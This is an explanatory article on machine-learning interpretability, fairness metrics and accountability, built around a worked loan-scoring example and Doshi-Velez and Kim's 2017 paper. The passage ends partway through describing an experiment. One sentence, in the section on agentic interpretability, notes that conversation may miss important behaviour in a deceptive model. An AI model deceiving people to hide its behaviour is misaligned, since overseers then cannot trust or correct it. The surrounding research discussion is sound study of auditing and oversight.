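# Interpretability, bias detection and accountability: whether explanations expose discrimination and whether models must be interpretable

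## What do interpretability, bias and accountability mean?

Machine-learning models help banks decide whom to lend to, employers whom to interview and welfare agencies whose claims to investigate. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how such a model reaches its outputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain a system or present it in terms a human can understand. Interpretability matters for law and policy because people hope that someone who understands a model will be able to notice when it discriminates, and then hold the organisation behind it accountable for the result.

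Researchers disagree about how far that hope is justified. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, hold that checking a model for racial or gender bias is much harder when nobody understands how it works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do. The terms used in this debate come from statistics, computer science and public administration, and nearly all of them can be introduced with the example of one refused loan.

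### A refused loan

A bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The bank bases its decision on a model, a formula that turns facts about an applicant, called features, into a score. The formula contains numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the scores fit the outcomes of past loans as closely as possible. The bank then applies the same formula to every new applicant and lends to anyone whose score reaches a threshold.

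Suppose that training has produced this very small model (the numbers are invented):

score = income in thousands of pounds + 2 × years in current job − 5 if the applicant's postcode is on a certain list

The bank lends at 50 points or more. The applicant has spent five years in the same job and lives in a listed postcode, so the score is 30 + 10 − 5 = 35.

A model of this kind can only be as good as its training data. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the training data leave out the people it turned away. The paper also notes that some records count only loans from formal banking institutions. Such records may understate how reliably immigrant communities repay, because these communities have historically done more of their borrowing informally.

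### Direct and indirect bias

Race and sex are protected attributes, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on them. A model has a direct bias if it uses the attribute itself, for instance by deducting points from women. The bank's formula doesn't use any protected attribute. But if most people in the listed postcodes belong to one ethnic minority, the five-point deduction falls mainly on that minority. The postcode is then a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute, and the resulting bias is indirect.

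This is why deleting the race column from the data is not enough to rule out discrimination, as the Stanford MS&E 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* explains, using ZIP codes as an example of a proxy. Mitchell and colleagues observe that when a model has many inputs, some combination of them may predict the protected attribute well, even if no single input does.

Bias in this sense is also broader than unlawful discrimination. Wachter and colleagues caution that proving a protected attribute influenced a decision does not prove the decision was illegal, since the law sometimes accepts a justification.

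### Measuring the outcomes

An outcome test compares a model's decisions or errors across groups without examining how the model works. The formulas below use the notation of Mitchell and colleagues. A is a person's group, and X is all the other features. D is the decision, with D = 1 if the model selects the person. Y is the actual outcome, with Y = 1 if the person has the property the model is meant to predict.

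In lending, D = 1 means that the bank approves the loan and Y = 1 that the borrower repays. In a system for detecting welfare fraud, D = 1 means that the system flags a claimant and Y = 1 that the claimant committed fraud. A "positive" is therefore good news for a borrower but bad news for a claimant, which causes confusion when people compare results from different fields.

- Selection rate, the share approved or flagged: P(D = 1 | A = a). This is simply the proportion of group a that the model selects.
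- False positive rate (FPR): P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). Among honest claimants in the group, it is the share whom the system flags. Among borrowers who would default, it is the share who get a loan anyway.
- False discovery rate (FDR): P(Y = 0 | D = 1, A = a). Among flagged claimants, it is the share who did nothing wrong. Among approved loans, it is the share that go bad.
- Flip rate: P(δ(a, X) ≠ δ(a′, X)), where δ is the model's decision rule. It is the share of decisions that change when someone alters the protected attribute from a to a′ and leaves everything else as it was.

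The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to mix up because they count the same mistakes but divide by different totals. The false positive rate is the chance that an honest claimant is wrongly flagged, while the false discovery rate is the share of an investigator's flags that are mistaken. In lending, the mistake that hurts applicants most directly is refusing someone who would have repaid. This is a false negative, and its rate is P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a). The rate is hard to measure because the bank never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

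When the base rate P(Y = 1) differs between groups, the selection rate, FPR and FDR generally cannot all be equal across them, because FDR × P(D = 1) and FPR × P(Y = 0) both equal the share of a group that the model wrongly selects. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a closely related conflict for tools that predict reoffending. If base rates differ between groups and false discovery rates are equal, the false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal.

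Unlike the group measures, the flip rate compares each person with an altered copy of the same person, so differences in income or job history between groups cannot affect it. However, it detects only direct bias. The bank's formula has a flip rate of zero because race is not among its inputs, no matter how many minority applicants lose points for their postcode. If a model takes free text such as a CV, an auditor has to alter the words that reveal the attribute, often a name or a pronoun.

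### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Anyone who sees the bank's formula can recompute the score and find the postcode deduction. That makes it an interpretable model, one whose own form shows how it decides. Rudin and colleagues define such models by the constraints they obey, which vary from field to field. For data in tables the usual constraint is sparsity, meaning few features or few rules. In training, the computer then minimises

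average error + C × penalty for being hard to interpret

where the penalty might be the number of features in the formula and C sets how much accuracy the designers would give up for a simpler model.

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. According to Rudin and colleagues, this can be because the formula is too complicated for any human or because its owner keeps it secret. If the bank refused to disclose its short formula, the formula would be a black box to the applicant until it was published. A formula with millions of weights would remain a black box even after publication.

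Post-hoc explanations of complicated models come from a separate method applied after training. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe them as simpler models that approximate the original. An approximation can be wrong, so every post-hoc explanation raises the question of faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model computes. The bank's formula is itself the model, so the question doesn't arise there.

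Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the patterns a model follows ("listed postcodes lose five points"). A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision ("this applicant fell 15 points short, mostly because of income"). Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global understanding may matter more for detecting bias and local understanding for justifying individual decisions. Neither kind can replace the other. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) stress that a feature can matter a great deal in one case and little overall, or the reverse.

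### How the common explanation methods work

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

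SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, starts from the model's average output and adds the applicant's features one at a time, recording how far each one moves the expected output. How far a feature moves it can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. This gives one number per feature, and the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

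For a linear formula with independent features, each SHAP number is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns £40,000 and has four years in the job, and two in five applicants live in listed postcodes. The average score is then 40 + 8 − 2 = 46. The refused applicant gets −10 for income, +2 for years in the job and −3 for postcode, which together lower the score from 46 to 35. The postcode gets −3 rather than −5 because the average already includes a deduction of 2. LIME and SHAP are both feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output.

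A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. Here, an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Wachter and colleagues compute such statements by searching for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ × (model's output for x′ − desired output)² + distance between x and x′

where x is the real applicant and λ is a number that they raise until the output comes close enough to the desired one. Their distance adds up the changes in all features, each scaled by how much that feature normally varies, which favours answers that alter only a few things. Several counterfactuals can be true at once: another seven and a half years in the same job would also have brought this applicant to 50 points.

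Saliency maps show which pixels most affect an image classifier's score for a class, such as "dog". In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculate how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The pixels with the largest response appear brightest on the map. These maps tend to be noisy, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and a common alternative, Grad-CAM, does the calculation on a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser heatmap that is more specific to the class.

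### Audits and levels of access

An audit is a structured examination of a system against a standard. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation being audited, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. An auditor's findings depend on their level of access to the system. The table's names for the access levels come from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

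| Level of access | What the auditor has | What that allows in the bank's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only (black-box access) | The model's answers to any inputs the auditor chooses | Submitting real or invented applicants, comparing approval rates, running LIME |
| Model file (white-box access) | The weights and internal calculations, and the ability to train the model further | All of the above, plus reading the formula directly and using methods that need internal calculations, such as saliency maps |
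| Training data, code and records (outside-the-box access) | The material from which the developers built the model, and their own test results | Seeing whom the past loans leave out and what goal the developers set |

In various grey-box arrangements, the auditor sees some internal values, which is more than the outputs alone but less than the full model file. The auditor cannot calculate two of the outcome measures, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate, from queries alone. Both require knowing who actually repaid, and only the bank's records contain that.

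"Black-box access" is easily confused with "black box", but it describes the auditor's access to a model rather than the model itself. An auditor can have every weight of a large neural network and still not understand it.

Training data alone reveal little about how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur explain that developers can build many models from the same data, and that these may differ in accuracy and fairness. They conclude that every meaningful audit needs at least black-box access, which lets auditors query the model and see its outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more, partly because a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. Cen and Alur also accept that outputs alone are not always enough. For example, outputs cannot show what the developers intended, and intent matters in much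 of US law.

### Accountability

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely to praise openness or good conduct, but Bovens's narrower definition makes it possible to check whether accountability exists in a given case.

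In the loan case, the actor is the bank rather than the model, which cannot justify anything or suffer a penalty. The forum might be a court, a financial regulator or an ombudsman. Ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish, so Bovens writes of "consequences" rather than sanctions, since bad publicity or pressure from a more powerful body can be enough. But accountability requires that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the bank is merely providing information.

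Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability on this definition. If the bank published its formula but nobody had the standing to question it, the bank would still answer to no one. Bovens also allows the actor to report on how it performed its tasks, on outcomes or on procedures. A bank might give a regulator its formula, approval and error rates for each group, or a record of how it built and tested the model. The definition alone does not determine which of these the regulator should accept.

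## Why did Doshi-Velez and Kim call for a science of interpretability?

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain, wanted to settle when a model needs to be interpretable and how to tell whether it is. Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years, but researchers agreed on neither point. Doshi-Velez and Kim began by considering what people can and cannot tell a computer to optimise.

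People want a model to be safe and not to discriminate, as well as to be accurate. Accuracy is easy to put into a formula, but nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every confounding factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Training improves only what the formula measures, and testers find only the faults they think to look for, so both can miss a fault that nobody anticipated. If the system can explain its reasoning, a person can check that reasoning against aims that nobody wrote down.

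Suppose the bank with the five-point postcode deduction is worried about sex discrimination, so it checks its model and finds that it approves men and women at the same rate. Nobody thinks to compare ethnic groups, so the deduction goes unnoticed until a loan officer reads the formula and asks where the list of postcodes came from. The officer needs no definition of fairness to find the deduction suspicious, but does need to know who lives in those postcodes, which the formula doesn't show.

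Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one of the ways to make such gaps visible. Kim made a similarly limited claim in a tutorial on the paper at the 2017 ICML conference, saying that interpretability is not safety but can help expose safety problems.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the underlying problem "incompleteness" in how people formalise a task, and they distinguish it from uncertainty. In their example, an estimate of a missile's location from several sources is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be and reason from there. Incompleteness produces an error of unknown size because something that matters is missing from the calculation.

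The bank faces both problems. If 80 of 100 past borrowers from some town repaid, the standard error of that 80% repayment rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. With 10,000 borrowers it would fall to 0.4 points. The bank can state this uncertainty and reduce it by collecting more data. But suppose the bank trains its model only to predict repayment, and has never decided whether it is acceptable to deduct points for living in a minority neighbourhood. A million more loans would make the predictions more precise but wouldn't settle that question. Kim writes in her tutorial slides that more data or a cleverer algorithm won't help with this kind of problem.

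### The five scenarios

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which such gaps arise. In science, a researcher wants knowledge but has no formula for what counts as knowledge, so they ask for explanations instead. In safety, engineers cannot list every case in which a complex system might fail.

Kim's tutorial illustrates the safety problem with a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the data because doctors saw them as high-risk and treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat urgently would have given these patients less of the care that protected them. Testing the model on past patients would only have confirmed the pattern.

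A system's objective may also fail to match its users' full goal. A clinical system might choose drugs that control cholesterol best, without considering whether patients will keep taking them. Two well-defined aims can also conflict, as privacy and non-discrimination do when a bank has to record its applicants' race to compare approval rates. The bank may not know in advance how much of one aim it must give up for the other.

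The remaining scenario, ethics, is the closest to lending. A bank may want a fair model for approving loans but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode. Or it may encode protections for particular groups and still miss a bias it hadn't considered. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of such a bias is gender bias in word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a computer learns from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The text linked some occupations with men and others with women, so the embeddings did too. Nobody intended this, and people noticed it only afterwards.

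This is good evidence that developers overlook biases, but weaker evidence that explanations expose them, since Doshi-Velez and Kim don't say how anyone found this one. And once people knew about the bias, a routine test could catch it, for instance by checking whether the numbers for "nurse" are closer to those for "she" than to those for "he".

### When no explanation is necessary

Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for an explanation if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can only qualify under the second condition, because a failure can kill people. The ad server is a more doubtful example, because a server that decides who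 sees a job advert can do real harm to the people who never see it.

Lending, hiring and welfare investigations don't meet either condition. Wrong decisions have serious consequences, and a model's long record of use may prove little about discrimination. A lender can use a model for decades and see its borrowers repay on schedule without ever comparing how the model treats different groups.

Kim's tutorial gave another reason to do without interpretability, which is to stop people from gaming the system. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that borrowers can improve the debt ratio used in credit scoring by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which does not make them any more able to repay. This risk may justify keeping a scoring formula from applicants, but not from an auditor.

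### What formal definitions of fairness leave undone

Doshi-Velez and Kim weaken their own fairness example by acknowledging that researchers on fairness and privacy had formally defined their aims, and that rigorous work had flourished as a result, without the need for interpretability. In her slides, Kim states the general rule that once people have formalised an aim, they may not need interpretability to pursue it.

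Interpretability is still useful because a formal measure covers only the groups and errors that someone chose to measure, and the bank cannot test every group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups, because each characteristic can be yes, no or left open. If the bank tested all of them at the usual 5% significance level, it could expect roughly 2,950 false alarms even from a model that treated every group alike. The bank therefore needs some idea of where to look, which an explanation might provide.

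Formal definitions of fairness can also conflict, as Chouldechova showed for error rates, and no calculation can determine which one a lender ought to satisfy. Understanding why two groups' rates differ may help people choose. But the concession narrows the argument considerably, because ordinary testing can replace explanation whenever someone defines a kind of unfairness well enough to measure it.

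### "You'll know it when you see it"

Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers usually supported claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models, such as rule lists or linear formulas with few features, to be interpretable and then looked for the best model in that class. They complained that both approaches relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

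They saw some value in this, since the people judging the explanations were at least human, and so the right subjects for such a test. But intuition cannot settle whether all rule lists are equally easy to follow, or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses a few typical examples. Kim demonstrated the problem on the tutorial's audience using decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions and a standard example of an interpretable model. Kim showed a small tree and asked people to clap, stomp or raise a hand as soon as they had worked out its answer, then moved on to larger and larger trees. Finally, Kim asked the audience to explain the overall logic of the largest tree and to guess which feature mattered most.

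Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed that researchers match their evidence to their claims. Someone who claims that a method helps doctors make diagnoses, for example, should test it with doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the tests into three levels, from experiments with people doing real work down to calculations that involve no people.

### The proposed repository of tasks

To connect these levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table in which each row is a real task and each column is a method. A cell records how well the method worked on the task. One cell might show how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors to identify pneumonia patients under 30. An algorithm could then look for hidden factors behind the results. It would give each task i a short list of numbers uᵢ, and each method j a list vⱼ, such that

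performance of method j on task i ≈ uᵢ · vⱼ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Recommendation services use the same technique to guess how a viewer will rate a film. Here it would predict which methods suit a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed at what some of the factors would be, such as the user's expertise and the time available. A doctor at the bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while someone checking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it.

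To fill in the table, researchers would need shared repositories of tasks, like the dataset collections they already use but with people as the judges. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested, for example, a repository of loan-discrimination cases in which the system's output has to help a lawyer reach a decision. Ideally, experts would be paid to evaluate methods in their own field. They acknowledged the cost, since every cell requires its own experiment and a table of 20 tasks and 15 methods would need 300.

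Four years later, researchers still had little to put in such a table. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, grouped explanation methods into eight clusters and drew a diagram showing them alongside their claimed uses. A cloud fills the space between the two because few studies had established which method serves which use.

Several later projects resemble parts of the proposal. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, which Doshi-Velez co-wrote with Liao, Zhang and others, surveyed specialists and crowd workers about which qualities of an explanation matter for which use. The survey collected opinions about explanations, whereas the table requires measured performance. *FIND* (2023) is a shared benchmark for interpretability methods, but it tests how well they describe functions, which is a very different task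 from helping a lawyer with a loan file.

Doshi-Velez and Glassman (2024), in *Comment of Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena L. Glassman*, asked the US standards agency NIST to support a free, open benchmarking platform with a public scoreboard. Members of marginalised communities would write the tests. Like the 2017 proposal, this one relies on people who know the subject to judge, but its tests would measure how well language models handle a community's language and culture.

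None of these projects is a collection of loan-discrimination cases with lawyers as judges, and researchers still complain about the lack of realistic tests. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks new methods. The checklist in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) includes a question about whether researchers have tried their method on people in its intended setting.

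### Lipton's critique

Zachary Lipton had reached a similar diagnosis a year before Doshi-Velez and Kim, though he didn't call the problem incompleteness. He thought people demand interpretability when the objective used in training doesn't match the real consequences of using the model. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to improve productivity while being ethical and legal, but typically cannot optimise directly for ethics or legality.

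But Lipton doubted that any single property could meet all these demands. "Interpretable" may mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure reliably arrives at one solution. People also use the word for post-hoc explanations, which may not show how the model works at all. A model can be interpretable in one sense and not in another. For instance, a linear formula with thousands of terms may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

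Even a readable formula can mislead an auditor. In Lipton's example of a formula that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The bank's postcode deduction might likewise grow or shrink when the bank adds another feature, so its size alone doesn't measure how badly the model treats people in that postcode.

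Lipton's warning about post-hoc explanations is a more serious problem for Doshi-Velez and Kim's case. Developers who tune explanations to please people may end up with plausible but misleading ones, which would hide the faults they were supposed to expose. People already give such explanations. Lipton cites reports that admissions decisions credited to virtues such as "leadership" often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

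Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition doesn't rule out unfaithful explanations, because it requires explanations to be understandable but doesn't mention faithfulness. The testing they insist on gives better protection. If auditors who see the explanations catch no more discrimination than auditors who don't, the method has failed, even if it looks convincing.

### Krishnan's critique

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a "black box problem" at all. Part of Krishnan's argument, which resembles Lipton's, is that the word "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature, such as a small number of rules, makes a model interpretable.

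Krishnan also argues that people who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. They often want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and could pursue that goal directly by whatever method works. For instance, a bank could check for discrimination by running an outcome test.

Krishnan also separates explaining a decision from justifying it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, quotes a comparison with someone who is asked the reason for an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. Similarly, the bank's formula shows that the bank deducts five points for living in a listed postcode, but not whether it is right to do so. In a related argument, *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people who want fair procedures and decisions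 they can contest need to understand why a decision is correct, and that this helps them more than access to the algorithm's inner workings.

Doshi-Velez and Kim could accept much of this. They too treat interpretability mainly as a means, and their concession about fairness research is close to Krishnan's argument. Krishnan says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. The remaining dispute is over how often people can state their goal precisely enough to pursue it directly.

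Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) give the best reply on this point in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, which compares ways of checking whether an AI system behaves as promised. They agree that when a goal can be quantified, people can simply measure whether a system meets it. They also note that monitoring outcomes can pick up many small disparities in loan decisions that a person inspecting the model might miss. But someone generally has to decide in advance what data to collect. A lender that monitors outcomes only by race, gender and age won't learn that its model serves some unexpected group badly, or why a problem occurs.

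They argue that post-hoc methods are meant to show all the factors behind an output, so people can discover flaws they weren't looking for. In their example, someone inspects a model that detects cash machines and wonders why the explanation highlights a person standing in front of one.

This is a good answer when the task is to find a fault nobody suspected, but Krishnan's approach is better for confirming one. After the loan officer notices the postcode list, the bank still has to compare outcomes to find out how much harm the deduction does.

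The reply also assumes that people will notice what an explanation shows them, but Kim and Doshi-Velez themselves give a reason to doubt this. Many saliency methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one that made random predictions. They think researchers overlooked this partly because the maps showed what people expected to see. An auditor who expects a model to be fair could make the same mistake.

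Other researchers have responded to Krishnan by making narrower claims. Chen and colleagues compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments, such as an X-ray, which can reveal a broken bone without giving a broad understanding of the patient's health. They also want researchers to show that conventional checks are not enough before turning to an explanation method. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it can improve a specified decision. By that standard, an explanation that cannot help an auditor catch discrimination has no value for that purpose.

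In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the more ambitious argument that interpretability could reveal faulty mechanisms and predict problems before they arise, making it a richer form of evaluation than performance scores. But they say this depends on whether the methods can be trusted, and they ask for claims that other researchers can reproduce and try to refute.

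### What Doshi-Velez and Kim have argued since

Kim has come to value understanding for its own sake. In *Beyond interpretability*, a keynote at ICLR 2022, Kim argued that researchers should study AI systems as scientific objects as well as build tools to explain them. Kim's ultimate goal was a language that lets people learn from AI. *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words for concepts that machines have and humans lack.

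In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should act as teachers, working out what a user already knows and explaining themselves in conversation. They contrast this with earlier work that treated explanations mainly as a means to goals such as debugging or trust. They admit that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and suggest inspecting models directly when the stakes are high.

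If understanding is valuable in itself, Krishnan's complaint about means and ends no longer applies. But valuing understanding for its own sake does not help a bank find discrimination in its lending. Kim's position on practical benefits has changed less. Kim and colleagues still call it critical to measure whether people do better at the final task, for example by debugging a model faster.

Doshi-Velez has focused more on practical decisions, including work with lawyers on accountability. In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that developers can check a narrow system before releasing it, partly by inspecting which features it uses. They don't think this works for large language models, which receive too many kinds of request to test in advance and are "too big to interpret for global qualities" such as relying on the right features. Users therefore have to check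 individual outputs as they work, with tools that make this easy.

In a 2024 interview for The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions*, Doshi-Velez also worried about the "boring AIs" that decide on credit, housing benefits and suspected fraud. These systems can shut out marginalised groups if they are done badly. Regulations require them to be fair and unbiased, but Doshi-Velez thought the big gap was in knowing how to measure that, which is the same incompleteness problem the original paper described seven years earlier.

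In the abstract of a talk, *Effective AI Decision Support*, Doshi-Velez (2026) names two assumptions behind the hope that interpretability improves decisions. The first is that designers can show the model, or at least its most relevant parts, to the person deciding, and the second is that this person will use the information to choose better. Doshi-Velez believes that models can help people make better decisions, but only if designers think carefully about both assumptions. The 2017 argument also depends on them, because a loan officer who never sees the list of postcodes, or sees no problem with it, won't report it.

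## How is interpretability evaluated?

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded test, the people who would use an explanation at work try it on their real task. In a human-grounded test, ordinary people do a simplified version of the task. A functionally-grounded test uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without involving people.

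Suppose the bank has replaced its short formula with a large model that nobody can read, and the new model also penalises the listed postcodes. A supplier offers software to explain the model's decisions. The bank could test, at any of the three levels, whether the software would help anyone find the penalty.

### Three tests of the same software

For an application-grounded test, the bank would ask fair-lending specialists to examine a set of loan models, some of which penalise a minority. Half the specialists would see the software's explanations and half would see only the usual statistics. Researchers would then compare how many biased models each group caught and how many fair ones it wrongly flagged as biased. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the software's explanations compared with ones written by people, which might help more.

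The main requirement is the specialists' time. If the software raised the detection rate from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 90 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If they confirmed it, the bank could claim that the software helps specialists find this kind of bias in this kind of model.

In a human-grounded test, crowd workers might see explanations of a few decisions and then guess how the model would treat another applicant from a listed postcode. This is much cheaper. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues paid 1,250 crowd workers $2.50 each, or $3,125 in all, for one experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Success would show that ordinary people can learn from the explanations how postcodes affect decisions, but not that they would think to look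 at postcodes unprompted, because the researchers' question already draws attention to them.

For a functionally-grounded test, a programmer could deliberately build a postcode penalty into many models and count how often the software lists postcode among the most important features. This requires only computing time, but it doesn't show whether a person would understand the list or find it suspicious. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such tests are most appropriate for kinds of explanation that have already succeeded with people. They also accept these tests for immature methods and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

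### Protocols for testing people

The simplest human-grounded protocol is forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. It measures people's preferences, and researchers can easily bias the result by accident. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found studies that compared a new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

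In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. For example, an applicant to the original bank earns £38,000, has six years in the job and lives in a listed postcode. Someone who understands the formula will calculate a score of 38 + 12 − 5 = 45 and predict a refusal. The prediction counts as correct even if the applicant would have repaid, because the test measures whether people understand the model.

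In counterfactual simulation, researchers also show people the output and ask what would have to change to get a different one. For this applicant, one correct answer is to move to an unlisted postcode, which would raise the score to 50. This protocol is the closest to a check for bias because researchers can ask directly about a proxy or a protected attribute.

### Measures that need no people

Fidelity is the usual way to put a number on faithfulness. If f is the model and g is a simpler formula offered as its explanation, then for n applicants

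fidelity = (number of applicants for whom g and f give the same decision) / n

To measure local fidelity, researchers compare the two only on cases close to the one they are explaining. LIME, for instance, chooses the g that minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where each z is an altered copy of the case and w(z) is larger for closer copies.

An explanation with high fidelity can still hide discrimination. Suppose someone explains the original bank's decisions with the formula "income + 2 × years in job, lend at 50", leaving out the postcode. The formula gives the wrong decision only for applicants in listed postcodes who score at least 50 but below 55 before the deduction. If two in five applicants live in listed postcodes and one in ten of those scores in that range, fidelity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 96%, and the other 4% are the people the bank refused because of their address.

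Sparsity is measured by counting the features a model uses, and the bank's formula uses three. A formula that used only the postcode would be sparser and far more discriminatory, so sparsity at best measures how easy a model is to read. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept it as a proxy for interpretability only if experiments have shown that people understand sparser models better.

Deletion tests check a feature attribution by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes:

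change after k deletions = |f(x) − f(x with its top k features replaced)|

For the applicant whom the bank refused with 35 points, replacing the income of £30,000 with the average of £40,000 changes the score by 10, while replacing the postcode with the average changes it by 3. An attribution that wrongly ranked postcode first would therefore do worse at the first step. But the result depends on the replacement value. If the tester substitutes an unlisted postcode instead, the score changes by 5. Chen and colleagues list this choice of baseline among the details that researchers must specify for a measure of importance to be meaningful. They note that the most common measure for counterfactual explanations is how often the suggested change alters the model's prediction.

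Randomisation checks test whether an explanation depends on the model. Kim and Doshi-Velez's example of misleading saliency maps came from such checks. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes two that Adebayo and colleagues ran in 2018. One replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, and the other trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Many of the maps hardly changed, and they often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained network. People also look at edges first, so the maps looked right to them.

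A saliency map can pass such a check, and so depend on the model, without helping anyone. Leavitt and Morcos cite one experiment in which saliency maps didn't improve people's predictions of a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which the maps helped only slightly.

### Cognitive chunks

Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize about what their table of tasks and methods would show, and several of these hypotheses concern "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. A chunk may be a raw input, a broader concept such as "neurological disorder", or a whole typical case. The number of chunks may matter, and so may their form, because one typical case contains much more information than one feature.

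What counts as a chunk also depends on the reader. A stranger to a city sees a list of 300 of its postcodes as 300 separate items, but someone who knows the city may recognise them as the neighbourhoods where one minority lives. The second reader has far less to remember and is much more likely to suspect discrimination.

The other hypotheses about methods concern how the chunks fit together. Rules and hierarchies may let people deal with a few chunks at a time. People may find it easier to follow a model in which more income always helps than one in which it helps only some applicants. They may also struggle with explanations that involve probabilities. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that the explanation a task needs depends on how much of the problem is unspecified. An auditor with a list of specific checks may need a different explanation from an auditor with only a general worry that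 a model is unfair.

### Do people who understand a model notice its mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the effects of the number of chunks and of showing people a model's formula. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. In the first three, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people either saw its formula or used it as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, chosen so that the two models' predictions almost always matched.

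In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at forward simulation. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better, on average, by simply following it.

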